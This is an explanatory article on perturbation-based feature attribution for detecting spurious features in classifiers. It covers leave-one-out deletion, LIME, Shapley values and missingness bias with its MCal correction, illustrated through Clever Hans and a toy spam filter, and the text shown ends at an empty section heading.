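# Finding spurious features in a classifier by deleting and replacing parts of its input

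## What perturbation measures

Perturbation-based feature attribution is a family of methods for finding which parts of an input affect a classifier's output. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, usually with a probability for each. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a chest radiograph "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A feature is any part or property of the input that an investigator can vary, such as a word, an image region, a table entry or the length of a message. The investigator perturbs the input by deleting or replacing a feature, then runs the classifier again and records how much the output changes. Researchers use these methods to explain single predictions and to detect classifiers that rely on spurious features, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of a radiograph.

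### Clever Hans

The reasoning is older than computers. In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans appeared to read, spell, add and recognise musical notes. His owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people looked for trickery and found none. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1907, English translation 1911) describes the tests that followed.

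Pfungst began by varying what the questioner knew. He showed the horse cards with numerals, sometimes so that the questioner knew the number and sometimes so that nobody present could see it. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of the 42 trials where the questioner knew the answer and in 8% of the 49 where the questioner did not. The card stood in front of the horse every time, so the numeral alone could not account for the right answers, and Hans was responding to something from the questioner.

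Next Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of the horse's view. Hans answered correctly in 89% of 56 trials with the questioner in view, but in only 2 of 35 with the questioner out of view. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the failures. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether the horse had peeked over the edge. Observers who counted such trials as blind concluded that Hans did not need to see anyone, which shows how a feature can seem irrelevant when it has been only partly removed.

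Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found the cue. Questioners bent forward very slightly after asking, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped him. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until 14, Hans tapped 14. Hans had already failed when the cue was removed, and now Pfungst could make him tap any number he chose by changing when he gave it.

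In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace the removal of features from a model's input to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance and attributes any difference in the outcome to that circumstance. They count 26 existing explanation methods that work by removing features. These methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they turn the measurements into a score.

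### A linear spam filter

With a very small classifier it is possible to check by hand what deletion measures. Suppose that a spam filter computes

logit = −1 + 3·[prize] + 2·[regards]

where each bracket equals 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. The logit is the filter's raw score for "spam". The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts it into a probability. The numbers 3 and 2 are learned weights. Training sets them, the filter stores them, and they stay the same for every message.

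An attribution score is the number that a method gives a feature for its influence on one prediction. Nobody will find it stored inside the model. The simplest way to get one is to take the output for the full input and subtract the output without the feature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write this as S(x) − S(x with feature i set to zero), where S is the model's output for the class of interest. For a message that contains both words, the deletions give these results:

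| Words left in the message | Logit | Drop in logit | Probability of spam | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" and "regards" | 4 | – | 0.982 | – |
| "regards" (without "prize") | 1 | 3 | 0.731 | 0.251 |
| "prize" (without "regards") | 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.101 |
| neither | −1 | 5 | 0.269 | 0.713 |

The drops in the logit equal the weights, 3 and 2, and they add up to the drop of 5 when both words are removed. But the drops in probability have a ratio of about 2.5, while the ratio of the weights is 1.5, and they add up to 0.352, about half of the 0.713 drop when both words are removed.

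This happens because the curve from logit to probability is steep in the middle and flattens towards 0 and 1. At a logit of 4 the curve is nearly flat, so losing the first two units lowers the probability by only 0.101. Losing the third, from 2 to 1, lowers it by another 0.150. Deleting "prize" removes all three units, while deleting "regards" removes only the first two. In a message that contains "regards" but not "prize", deleting "regards" lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.269, a drop of 0.462, although the word's weight is the same. A drop in probability therefore depends on both the strength of a feature and how close to certainty the output already was.

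With more than two classes, the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores to generate images that a network would score as highly as possible for a chosen class. Similarly, a lower probability of "spam" after a deletion might reflect weaker evidence for spam or stronger evidence for some other class. Probabilities still matter to whoever uses the filter. If it blocks everything above 0.5, deleting either word alone leaves the message blocked, which the logit drops of 3 and 2 show only when compared with the threshold.

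Weights and attribution scores are the same in this filter only because each word is either present or absent. Ancona and colleagues use a model of an investor's capital, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. If the investor puts 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, setting x₁ to zero lowers the result by 1,050 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 500, so the input with the smaller weight contributes more. This happens because a weight is the effect of one more unit of an input, and deletion removes all the units at once. In a linear model, the deletion score is therefore the weight times the input.

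The reason to suspect "regards" comes from knowledge of email rather than from the table, where it has a smaller weight than "prize" and causes a smaller drop when deleted. Spam often offers prizes, so a filter has some reason to count that word. Many ordinary emails end with "regards", yet its weight of 2 multiplies the odds of spam by about 7.4 whenever it appears. A message that contains "regards" but not "prize" gets a spam probability of 0.731. Perhaps most of the spam in the training data came from one bulk sender who always signed off that way. The weight is worth investigating, but an investigator would have to look at those messages before calling it a fault.

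### Deep networks and gradients

A deep network has no single weight for "regards" or any other word. It passes the input through many layers that combine words, so a word's effect depends on the other words in the input. For example, if logit = −1 + 4·[prize]·[claim], deleting "prize" lowers the logit by 4 if the message also contains "claim" and has no effect otherwise. Each result is the effect of deleting "prize" from one particular message, not the word's weight.

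Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, show that a non-linear classifier can rely on different features for different inputs. Their linear classifier separated species of iris by sepal width in every case, while a non-linear one used different combinations of width and length for different flowers. A deep network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. An investigator therefore has to collect scores for many inputs to learn what such a model does in general. The scores also depend on what replaces the deleted part. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the field and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort.

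Gradient methods instead compute the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes very slightly. Simonyan and colleagues showed that one backward pass gives the derivatives for all features at once. Deletion needs a new run for every feature, which can take hours for a single image, according to Ancona and colleagues. However, the derivative is accurate only near the original input. In Sarpong and Commey's example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), moving x from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened by then. Some gradient methods correct for this by averaging the derivative along the path between the two points. Deletion measures the change in output directly and requires only the ability to query the model. It also suits text better, because a word such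 as "prize" can be removed from an email but not reduced by a tiny amount.

### Spurious features and shortcuts

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, calls the correlation between such a feature and the label spurious, and uses the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on it. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. Others arise from the way people gathered the data, for example if a photographer's signature appears only on the pictures of waterbirds.

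*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled on one formal definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers one based on probability. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label beyond what the core part carries, and after deployment it carries none. In the spam filter, "regards" would improve the guess on training messages, even for someone who had already read the rest of the email, but would not improve it on later mail. This definition can disagree with the definition by task. Waterbirds will still appear in front of water after deployment, and if the background keeps its extra predictive value, it is spurious under the definition by task but not under the definition by probability.

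Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples set aside before training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut that also works on the held-out examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned the positions. No test on pictures from the original source can show whether a network uses shape, position or the number of white pixels, because all three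 distinguish the stars from the smaller moons equally well in those pictures.

The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in radiographs from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training set, so accuracy stays high throughout development and overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. A spam filter that counts "regards" would score better on held-out mail from the same archive than one that ignored the word.

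### Correlation, reliance and reason

A report that a classifier has picked up an odd feature may contain any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The claims are that the feature goes together with the label in the data (correlation), that the model's output depends on the feature (reliance), and that the feature is a proper ground for the label (reason). An investigator shows reliance by changing the feature and holding the rest of the input as fixed as possible. In the case of Hans, the questioner's head jerked up at the right number (correlation) and the horse stopped tapping when it did (reliance), but the jerk had no bearing on what 3 and 4 add up to (no reason).

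Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, supply evidence only for the first claim. They took five sets of speech recordings, four of which are used to detect depression, Parkinson's disease or the speech disorder dysarthria, and trained classifiers on only the stretches without speech. On the dysarthria recordings, with one set of audio features, the silence-only classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.90, against 0.87 for a classifier trained on the full audio. This pattern occurred often but not always. On one of the Parkinson's sets, the silence-only classifier scored 0.46 and the full-audio classifier 0.74. The dysarthria set also has only fifteen speakers, about three of them in the test portion, so the exact scores deserve little weight. The experiment does show that the silences contain information about the label. Testing whether a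 classifier trained on the full audio uses that information would require altering the silences, leaving the speech unchanged and observing that classifier's output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on images. In a widely used collection of photographs, about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner. An older type of classifier and a deep network both scored very well on the test set. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably lowered the older model's score for "horse" but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's classification from "car" to "horse". Only the older model relied on the tag, although both had been trained on photographs in which it was correlated with horses.

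Editing a picture cannot show whether a feature is a legitimate reason for the classifier's output, because that depends on what the label is for. The water behind a bird is spurious if the task is to sort birds by their bodily characteristics, but the classifier should use it if the task is to sort them by habitat. Deleting the water would lower the output by the same amount in either case.

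## Ways to remove a word or an image region

Deleting "prize" from the linear spam filter's input was easy because the filter adds up the weights of the words it finds, and an absent word adds nothing. Most classifiers have no way to represent an absent feature. An image network, for example, needs a value for every pixel. An investigator therefore has to decide how large a piece of the input to remove and what to put in its place, and the score depends on both.

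### Choosing what to remove

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguish the numbers a classifier computes with from the pieces of an input that make sense to a person. An image classifier works on three colour values per pixel, and a text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), instead represents the input as a row of ones and zeros that record whether each word or image region is present. It then removes many random combinations of these pieces and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs.

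For text, LIME ignores word order, so removing "regards" removes it everywhere in the message. To test only the "regards" in the closing line, an investigator would have to treat each occurrence as a separate piece. Single words can also be too small a unit to remove. If a classifier needs only one of two words, deleting either alone changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that deleting a single word only marginally reduces a text classifier's accuracy. Removing a whole phrase or sentence has a larger effect but does not show which word caused it.

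Removing a single pixel from an image takes away almost no information, because the neighbouring pixels ushave nearly the same colour. Investigators therefore often divide the image into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 has 196 pieces to test instead of 50,176. But the patch edges ignore the contents of the picture, so a hospital tag that straddles two patches stays half visible when only one is removed. A superpixel, which is a connected region of similar pixels that an algorithm finds by following changes in colour, fits objects better. However, its outline remains visible after removal, so a bird replaced with grey leaves a bird-shaped area that still shows a bird was there.

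Removing a region, however it is chosen, does not reveal that a classifier relies on a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Every superpixel has the tone, so removing one leaves the same evidence in all the others, and none stands out as important. Email length raises the same problem, because deleting one word from a 200-word email barely shortens it. To test for such a property, an investigator has to change it across the whole input, for instance by recolouring the photograph.

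### Replacing words

The most direct way to remove a word is to delete it and close the gap. This also shortens the text and often breaks its grammar, and the classifier may respond to those changes rather than to the loss of the word itself. Deleting "not" from "The parcel was not late" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "was" leaves an ungrammatical one. If a spam filter has learned that spam is short or badly written, deleting any word can push its output towards "spam".

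*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) uses deletion and two alternatives that keep the input the same length. One alternative sets the attention to a word to zero. Attention is the mechanism that passes information between words in a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, so setting it to zero stops the network from passing on that word's information. This method requires access to the model's internals, and it leaves a position that passes on no information, which normal text does not contain.

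The other alternative is to replace the word with a special mask token or, in some models, an "unknown word" token. This method assumes that the token carries no evidence for any class. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) shows why that assumption can fail. In its example, someone trains the language model BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then replaces each word with the mask token. The model never saw that token in the labelled examples, so its output for the token depends largely on settings such as the random starting weights. If that output is a 0.5 probability of "positive", a word with a probability of 0.6 gets a score of 0.1. If another training run gives the mask token a probability of 0.8, the same word gets −0.2, as if it were evidence against the positive label.

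A common objection to unnatural inputs is that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model the cause is clear, since the investigator replaced a feature and the output changed. They object instead that the resulting score partly reflects chance, when people expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data. To address this, they add copies of the training texts with half or more of the words removed, so that the model learns to handle gaps. This lowered test accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. The method requires being able to change how the classifier is trained.

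A language model can also fill the gap with a likely word. The sentence then reads naturally, but the model may put back the word that the investigator removed. Pham and colleagues studied a method that averages the classifier's output over BERT's suggestions, and found that it always gives highly predictable words a score near zero, however much the classifier depends on them.

This error can be large. In the spam filter, deleting "regards" from a message that didn't contain "prize" lowered the probability of spam by 0.462. If the message ends with "Kind regards" and the language model restores "regards" 95% of the time, the average drop is 0.05 × 0.462, or about 0.023. Words in stock phrases are easy to predict, so this method is weakest on the kind of word that an investigator might suspect of being spurious.

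Across three datasets and six measures of quality, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that the BERT method beats deleting one word at a time. But BERT's suggestions consistently improved LIME on several of the measures. A likely reason is that LIME removes many words at once, which damages a sentence far more than removing one.

### Replacing image regions and table entries

The usual replacement in images is a fixed colour. LIME greys out its superpixels, and other methods set the pixels to zero, which often means black. A fixed colour may not be neutral to the classifier, since black is also the colour of night skies and of the background in many medical scans. Painting a black square on a sunlit lawn adds an object with sharp edges. If a region is already black, painting it black changes nothing, so the region gets a score of zero even if the classifier relies on its darkness.

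Blurring a region avoids the sharp edges but leaves some of the information. Covert and colleagues note that blur fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains, and argue that it is not full removal because the output still depends on the original pixels. A small drop after blurring may therefore mean either that the region does not matter or that the classifier can still recognise it.

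A generative model can fill the removed region with new content that fits the surroundings, but this method relies on the model omitting the suspected feature. A model trained on radiographs that nearly all carry a hospital tag could well paint the tag back in.

In a table, zero may be a meaningful value, such as the age of a newborn patient. The column's average is less extreme, but it may not appear in any real row, such as 0.4 in a column that records "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Drawing the value from another row gives a real value but can create an impossible combination, such as a four-year-old with a driving licence. The meaning of the score depends on whether the draw takes the other columns into account.

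In a table column with a fixed set of values, LIME replaces the original value with a different one drawn from that set. Covert and colleagues point out that the result still depends on the value LIME was meant to remove. In a yes/no column, the replacement is always the opposite answer, so the score measures the effect of switching the answer rather than of withholding it.

With a vision transformer, the investigator can remove an image region without choosing a replacement colour. The network cuts an image into patches, attaches a position to each patch, and processes the resulting tokens with attention, so the investigator can drop the tokens for that region. The remaining tokens keep their positions, whereas deleting a word from a text moves all the later words forward. The method still assumes that the network works well with fewer tokens than it had in training.

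### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" for the distortion that a replacement itself causes, apart from the loss of the information underneath. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a small vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it needs a complete grid of pixels. The researchers removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels step by step, painting them black for ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for the transformer.

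When half of each image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network was probably responding to the pattern of the mask, since a grid of black squares resembles a crossword. The transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes. In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a partly masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing, while the transformer labelled it as a flatworm or sea slug.

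The drift could also have occurred because the masks covered something important, so Jain and colleagues removed patches in order of relevance, using a rough estimate of how much each one mattered. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the model's predictions were mostly unrelated to its original ones. The same pattern appeared when they filled the patches with an average colour, a random colour or a random colour for each pixel, and when they removed superpixels instead of patches. The effect was weaker with very large patches and with blurring, although people could still roughly guess the class of a fully blurred image.

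This bias carries over into explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists were little more similar than random lists. They then tested the explanations by blacking out the top-ranked patches. Removing patches from ResNet-50's own explanation changed its prediction about as fast as removing random patches, so the test could not distinguish a good explanation from a meaningless one.

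For the transformer with dropped tokens, the LIME explanations necessarily agreed perfectly across colours, because dropping tokens uses no colour. The removal test gives better evidence. Removing the patches picked out by the transformer's own explanation changed its predictions faster than removing random patches or those picked out by ResNet-50's explanation. The network also matters, since the transformer showed much less bias than ResNet-50 even with black patches, and dropping the tokens reduced it further.

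In another experiment, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still predicted the same other objects. The transformer's predictions changed less than ResNet-50's, but stability is not always a sign of accuracy. A network might use a person as evidence that the long object nearby is a tennis racket, and then its prediction ought to change when the person is removed. The experiment cannot distinguish this reliance from missingness bias.

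### Correcting the output with MCal

Jain and colleagues also reduced the bias in ResNet-50 by training it on images with half the patches blacked out, but retraining takes a lot of computation and produces a different model. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction called MCal, which needs less computation because it leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts only its outputs. In one of their examples, a network correctly found a brain tumour in a scan but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. The network still drifted towards "healthy" when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

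To measure the bias, they count how often the classifier predicts each class on the original inputs and how often it does so on masked inputs. They compare the two sets of shares with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ qₖ · ln(qₖ / pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of class k on the original inputs and qₖ its share on the masked ones. The result is zero if the shares are identical. If two classes each make up half of the original predictions and masking shifts them to 74% and 26%, the KL divergence is about 0.12. The measure uses only the totals, so it would miss the problem if equal numbers of predictions switched in each direction.

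The correction takes the classifier's logits on a masked input, written as a list z with one number per class, and replaces them with

Wz + b

where W is a square table of weights and b is a list of constants. For four classes this means 20 numbers to fit. MCal chooses them so that the corrected output on the masked input matches, as closely as possible, the class that the classifier predicted on the original input. The correct label plays no part. The fitting problem is convex, which means that it has no false optimum to get stuck in, and in the timed runs it took at most five seconds. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate.

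MCal was tested on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama 3.1 8B for exam questions, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, for tables. The masks were black patches for images, a made-up unknown word for questions, and column averages for tables. The KL divergences below are averages over the masking rates. "Built-in handling" means attention masks in the two transformers and XGBoost's own treatment of missing values.

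| Dataset | Input | Uncorrected | Retrained | Built-in handling | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | image | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | image | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | image | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | text | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA | text | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet | table | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
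| Breast Cancer | table | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (fetal heart rate) | table | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal reduced the measure on every dataset and beat retraining on all of them except the brain scans. Some of this advantage comes from fitting a separate correction for each masking rate. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction for all rates usually does worse than retraining.

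Jain and colleagues kept masked patches out of the attention, which worked well on ImageNet. The column for built-in handling shows that a version of this method helped only slightly on two of these image datasets and gave worse results on the brain scans. XGBoost's built-in treatment of missing values more than doubled the bias on two of the three tabular datasets. Changing the replacement value was no more reliable. On the breast tissue images, replacing regions with the average colour instead of black raised the KL divergence from 0.187 to 0.420.

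MCal needs the logits, which many commercial models do not provide. It may also overfit when there are many classes, since it would have to fit about a million numbers for a thousand classes. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) looks at confidence instead of shifts between classes. It reports that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on the kinds of perturbed input that explanation methods use.

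### Could the correction hide a shortcut?

MCal's correction is meant to reproduce the classifier's prediction on the original input, even when the mask covers the evidence that produced that prediction. The correction could therefore mislead someone looking for shortcuts.

Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia only from a hospital tag. It gives pneumonia a probability of 0.881 when the tag is visible and 0.119 when it is not. Of 1,000 radiographs, 900 have the tag. An investigator masks each region of each radiograph with a probability of one half, which hides the tag on about 450 of them. Those 450 get the low output, as do the 100 that never had a tag. The classifier originally predicted pneumonia for 450 of these 550 radiographs, so the correction that best matches the original predictions raises the low output to 450/550, or 0.82, and moves the high output close to 1.

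Before the correction, masking the tag lowered the probability by 0.762 and changed the prediction. Afterwards, masking it lowered the probability by only about 0.18, the prediction stayed "pneumonia", and the KL divergence fell from about 0.63 to 0.11. This classifier had no missingness bias, because it responded to a masked tag exactly as it did to a missing one. The whole shift in its predictions came from reliance on the tag, so the fall in KL divergence only looks like a successful removal of bias.

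The effect depends on the data and on the amount of masking. If only 500 of the radiographs had the tag, the low output would rise to 0.33, and masking the tag would still change the prediction. With 900 tags but only one region in sixteen masked, a correction fitted for that masking rate would raise the low output to 0.36. In all these cases, the tag remains the only region with a score above zero, because MCal can distinguish the radiographs only by their logits. MCal can therefore weaken the evidence of a shortcut and hide a changed prediction, though in this example it does not attribute the prediction to another region.

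Covert and colleagues describe other methods that train a separate model to reproduce the full prediction from part of the input. This model approximates the average of the full predictions over all inputs that share the remaining features. MCal does something similar using only the logits. Its output of 0.82 is a reasonable estimate of the classifier's prediction for the whole radiograph, but an investigator who masks the tag wants to know what the classifier predicts without it.

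The experiments by Sridhar and colleagues do not show whether MCal helps find spurious features, because none of them uses a classifier with a known shortcut. On the brain scans, the model corrected with MCal kept more of its confidence when given only the top-ranked patches. But MCal trains the output on masked images to match the prediction on the original image, so confidence would tend to rise even if the ranking were no better. The corrected model also lost less confidence when the top-ranked patches were removed, which Sridhar and colleagues count as robustness. Hase and colleagues instead treat a large loss in this test as a sign of a good explanation, because it shows that the explanation found the features the model uses.

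In Sridhar and colleagues' examples, LIME gave less weight to the borders of the corrected brain scans, where medically relevant features are less likely to be. A doctor would probably find these explanations more sensible, but hospital tags also tend to be near the border, and if a classifier relied on one, its explanation should highlight that area. It is therefore safer to report the scores both with and without the correction, and to treat a feature that stands out only without it as unresolved.

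### Comparing with random removals

An investigator can check for missingness bias without retraining. Suppose that blacking out a hospital tag lowers the probability of pneumonia by 0.30. The investigator then blacks out, say, a hundred random regions of the same size and shape, one at a time, and records each drop. If the average is 0.28, nearly all of the effect comes from putting a black box on a radiograph. If only two of the hundred lower the probability by 0.30 or more, the tag's effect is unusually large. The random regions should be about as bright as the tag and as far from the edge, since a black box is much more conspicuous on a white rib than in a dark corner. For text, the investigator should delete the same number of words, preferably of the same kind, because losing a verb damages a sentence more than losing an adjective.

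The investigator then repeats the comparison with other replacements, such as grey, blur or generated content for an image, and deletion, a mask token or random words for text. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* averages its results over three replacements. For a single suspected feature, it is better to keep the results separate, because an average can hide a large effect that appears with only one replacement.

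Different ways of removing a word can give similar results. *SyntaxShap* (2024), which introduces a method for explaining text generation, compares blocking attention to a word with substituting a random token. The choice made little difference for Mistral 7B, while explanations for the older GPT-2 scored slightly worse with random tokens. The explanation methods ranked the same either way. This is reassuring for someone choosing between methods, but the scores of individual words may still have changed.

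If replacing the tag changes the classifier's output more than replacing random regions does, with every type of replacement, missingness bias is an unlikely explanation. If this is true for black and grey but not for generated content, the investigator should check the generated images before ruling out the tag, because the generator may have drawn it again.

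## Turning output changes into feature scores

Each masked copy of an input produces one new output, but an investigator usually wants one score per feature. A method must specify how to remove features, which output to measure, and how to combine the changes in that output into a score for each feature. These three choices can mostly be made independently, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

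The output is usually the logit or probability of the class that the classifier predicted. Some methods use the loss instead, which measures how far a prediction is from the correct label. If the word "regards" pushes every email towards "spam", deleting it always lowers the probability of spam, but it raises the loss for emails that are spam and lowers it for emails that are not. Averaged over many emails, these changes in loss could cancel out and make the word look unimportant. The probability is therefore better for finding out whether a classifier relies on a word, and the loss for finding out whether the word improves its predictions.

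### Removing one feature at a time

Leave-one-out, the method used on the linear spam filter, gives feature i the score f(x) − f(x without feature i), where x is the full input and f is the chosen output.

The version for images is called occlusion, and Covert and colleagues trace it to a 2014 paper by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus. The investigator covers a square of the image with a constant colour, records the output, moves the square a few pixels and repeats until the square has passed over the whole image. The drops in output form a heat map. A square 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 625 positions on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Because the positions overlap, at least one hides a 20-pixel hospital tag completely, which a fixed grid of patches may not do. The square also hides some tissue around the tag, so the bright area on the heat map is wider than the tag.

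Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, apply the same idea to words. They watch the loss L = −ln P, where P is the probability of the correct label, and score a word by the relative change:

importance = (L without the word − L with the word) / L with the word

The formula printed in their paper has the opposite sign, but this version matches their tables. They average the result over all test sentences that contain the word. A score of 1 means erasing the word doubles the loss, and a score of −0.9 means erasing it cuts the loss by 90%.

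In a network that classified the sentiment of film reviews, "masterpiece" had the highest score, 104. The score is so large partly because the method divides the change in loss by the original loss. If the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.99, a score of 104 would mean that erasing the word lowered that probability to 0.35. A fall from 0.60 to 0.35 would score only about 1.1. The ranking therefore favours words from sentences where the correct label already had a probability near 1.

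Negative scores mark words that push the network toward the wrong answer. Erasing "skip" from "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" gave the word a score of −0.83, because the network associated "skip" with bad reviews. But a negative score reveals a spurious word only when the word causes a mistake. A shortcut that leads to the right answer on the test data gets a positive score, like any useful word.

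### Fitting a linear model to random removals

LIME removes many features at once and works out afterwards how much each one contributed. Ribeiro and colleagues start by making N masked copies of the input. For each copy, they draw a random number of pieces to keep and then choose the pieces at random, so some copies are nearly complete and others nearly empty. They run the classifier on every copy z and record the output f(z). Each copy then gets a weight that depends on how close it is to the original:

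π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance, such as the cosine distance for text, and σ is a width that the investigator chooses.

If an email has 20 different words and σ is 0.25, a copy missing one word has a weight of 0.99 and a copy missing ten has a weight of 0.25. If σ is 0.75, the copy missing ten words still has a weight of 0.86. These weights use distances between the rows of ones and zeros that record which words are present. With a small σ, the explanation therefore describes the classifier's behavior near the original email, while a large σ produces an average over heavily masked emails, where missingness bias is strongest.

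Finally, LIME fits a surrogate model, which is a simple model that imitates the classifier around this one input. The surrogate g is a weighted sum of the ones and zeros, and the fit makes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible. The fitted weights are the attribution scores. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects K features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and then refits the weights of those K alone. A shortcut that ranks eleventh will not appear in a list of ten.

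In 2016, explaining one random forest prediction using 5,000 masked copies took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one image prediction by Google's Inception network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no linear surrogate that fits if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. An investigator can check the fit by comparing the surrogate's output g(z) with the classifier's output f(z) on the masked copies. A large difference is a reason to distrust the scores.

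### Averaging over every order

In the linear spam filter, the separate drops in probability for "prize" and "regards" added up to only about half of the drop from removing both, because leave-one-out removed each word only while the other was present. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a payoff among players, also includes each word's effect when the other is absent.

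The Shapley method starts with every feature removed, restores them one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in output when it returns. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the spam filter, restoring "prize" adds 0.612 if it comes first and 0.251 if it comes second, which averages to 0.431. Restoring "regards" adds 0.462 or 0.101, which averages to 0.282. The two values add up to 0.713, the full drop in output from removing both words.

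Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write the same average as a sum over subsets:

φᵢ = Σ [f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T)] / [n · C(n − 1, |T|)]

Here n is the number of features, T runs over every subset that leaves out feature i, |T| is the number of features in T, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such subsets of that size. The denominator gives every size the same total weight, so a word's effect in an almost empty email counts as much as its effect in an almost complete one. SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, usually replaces removed features with values from other inputs.

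For longer inputs, investigators randomly sample orders in which to restore the features. For each order, they restore the features one by one, record how much each one changes the output, and average each feature's changes over the sample. They can also estimate the Shapley values by regression, as KernelSHAP does. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to masked copies of the input, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values.

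### Two cues

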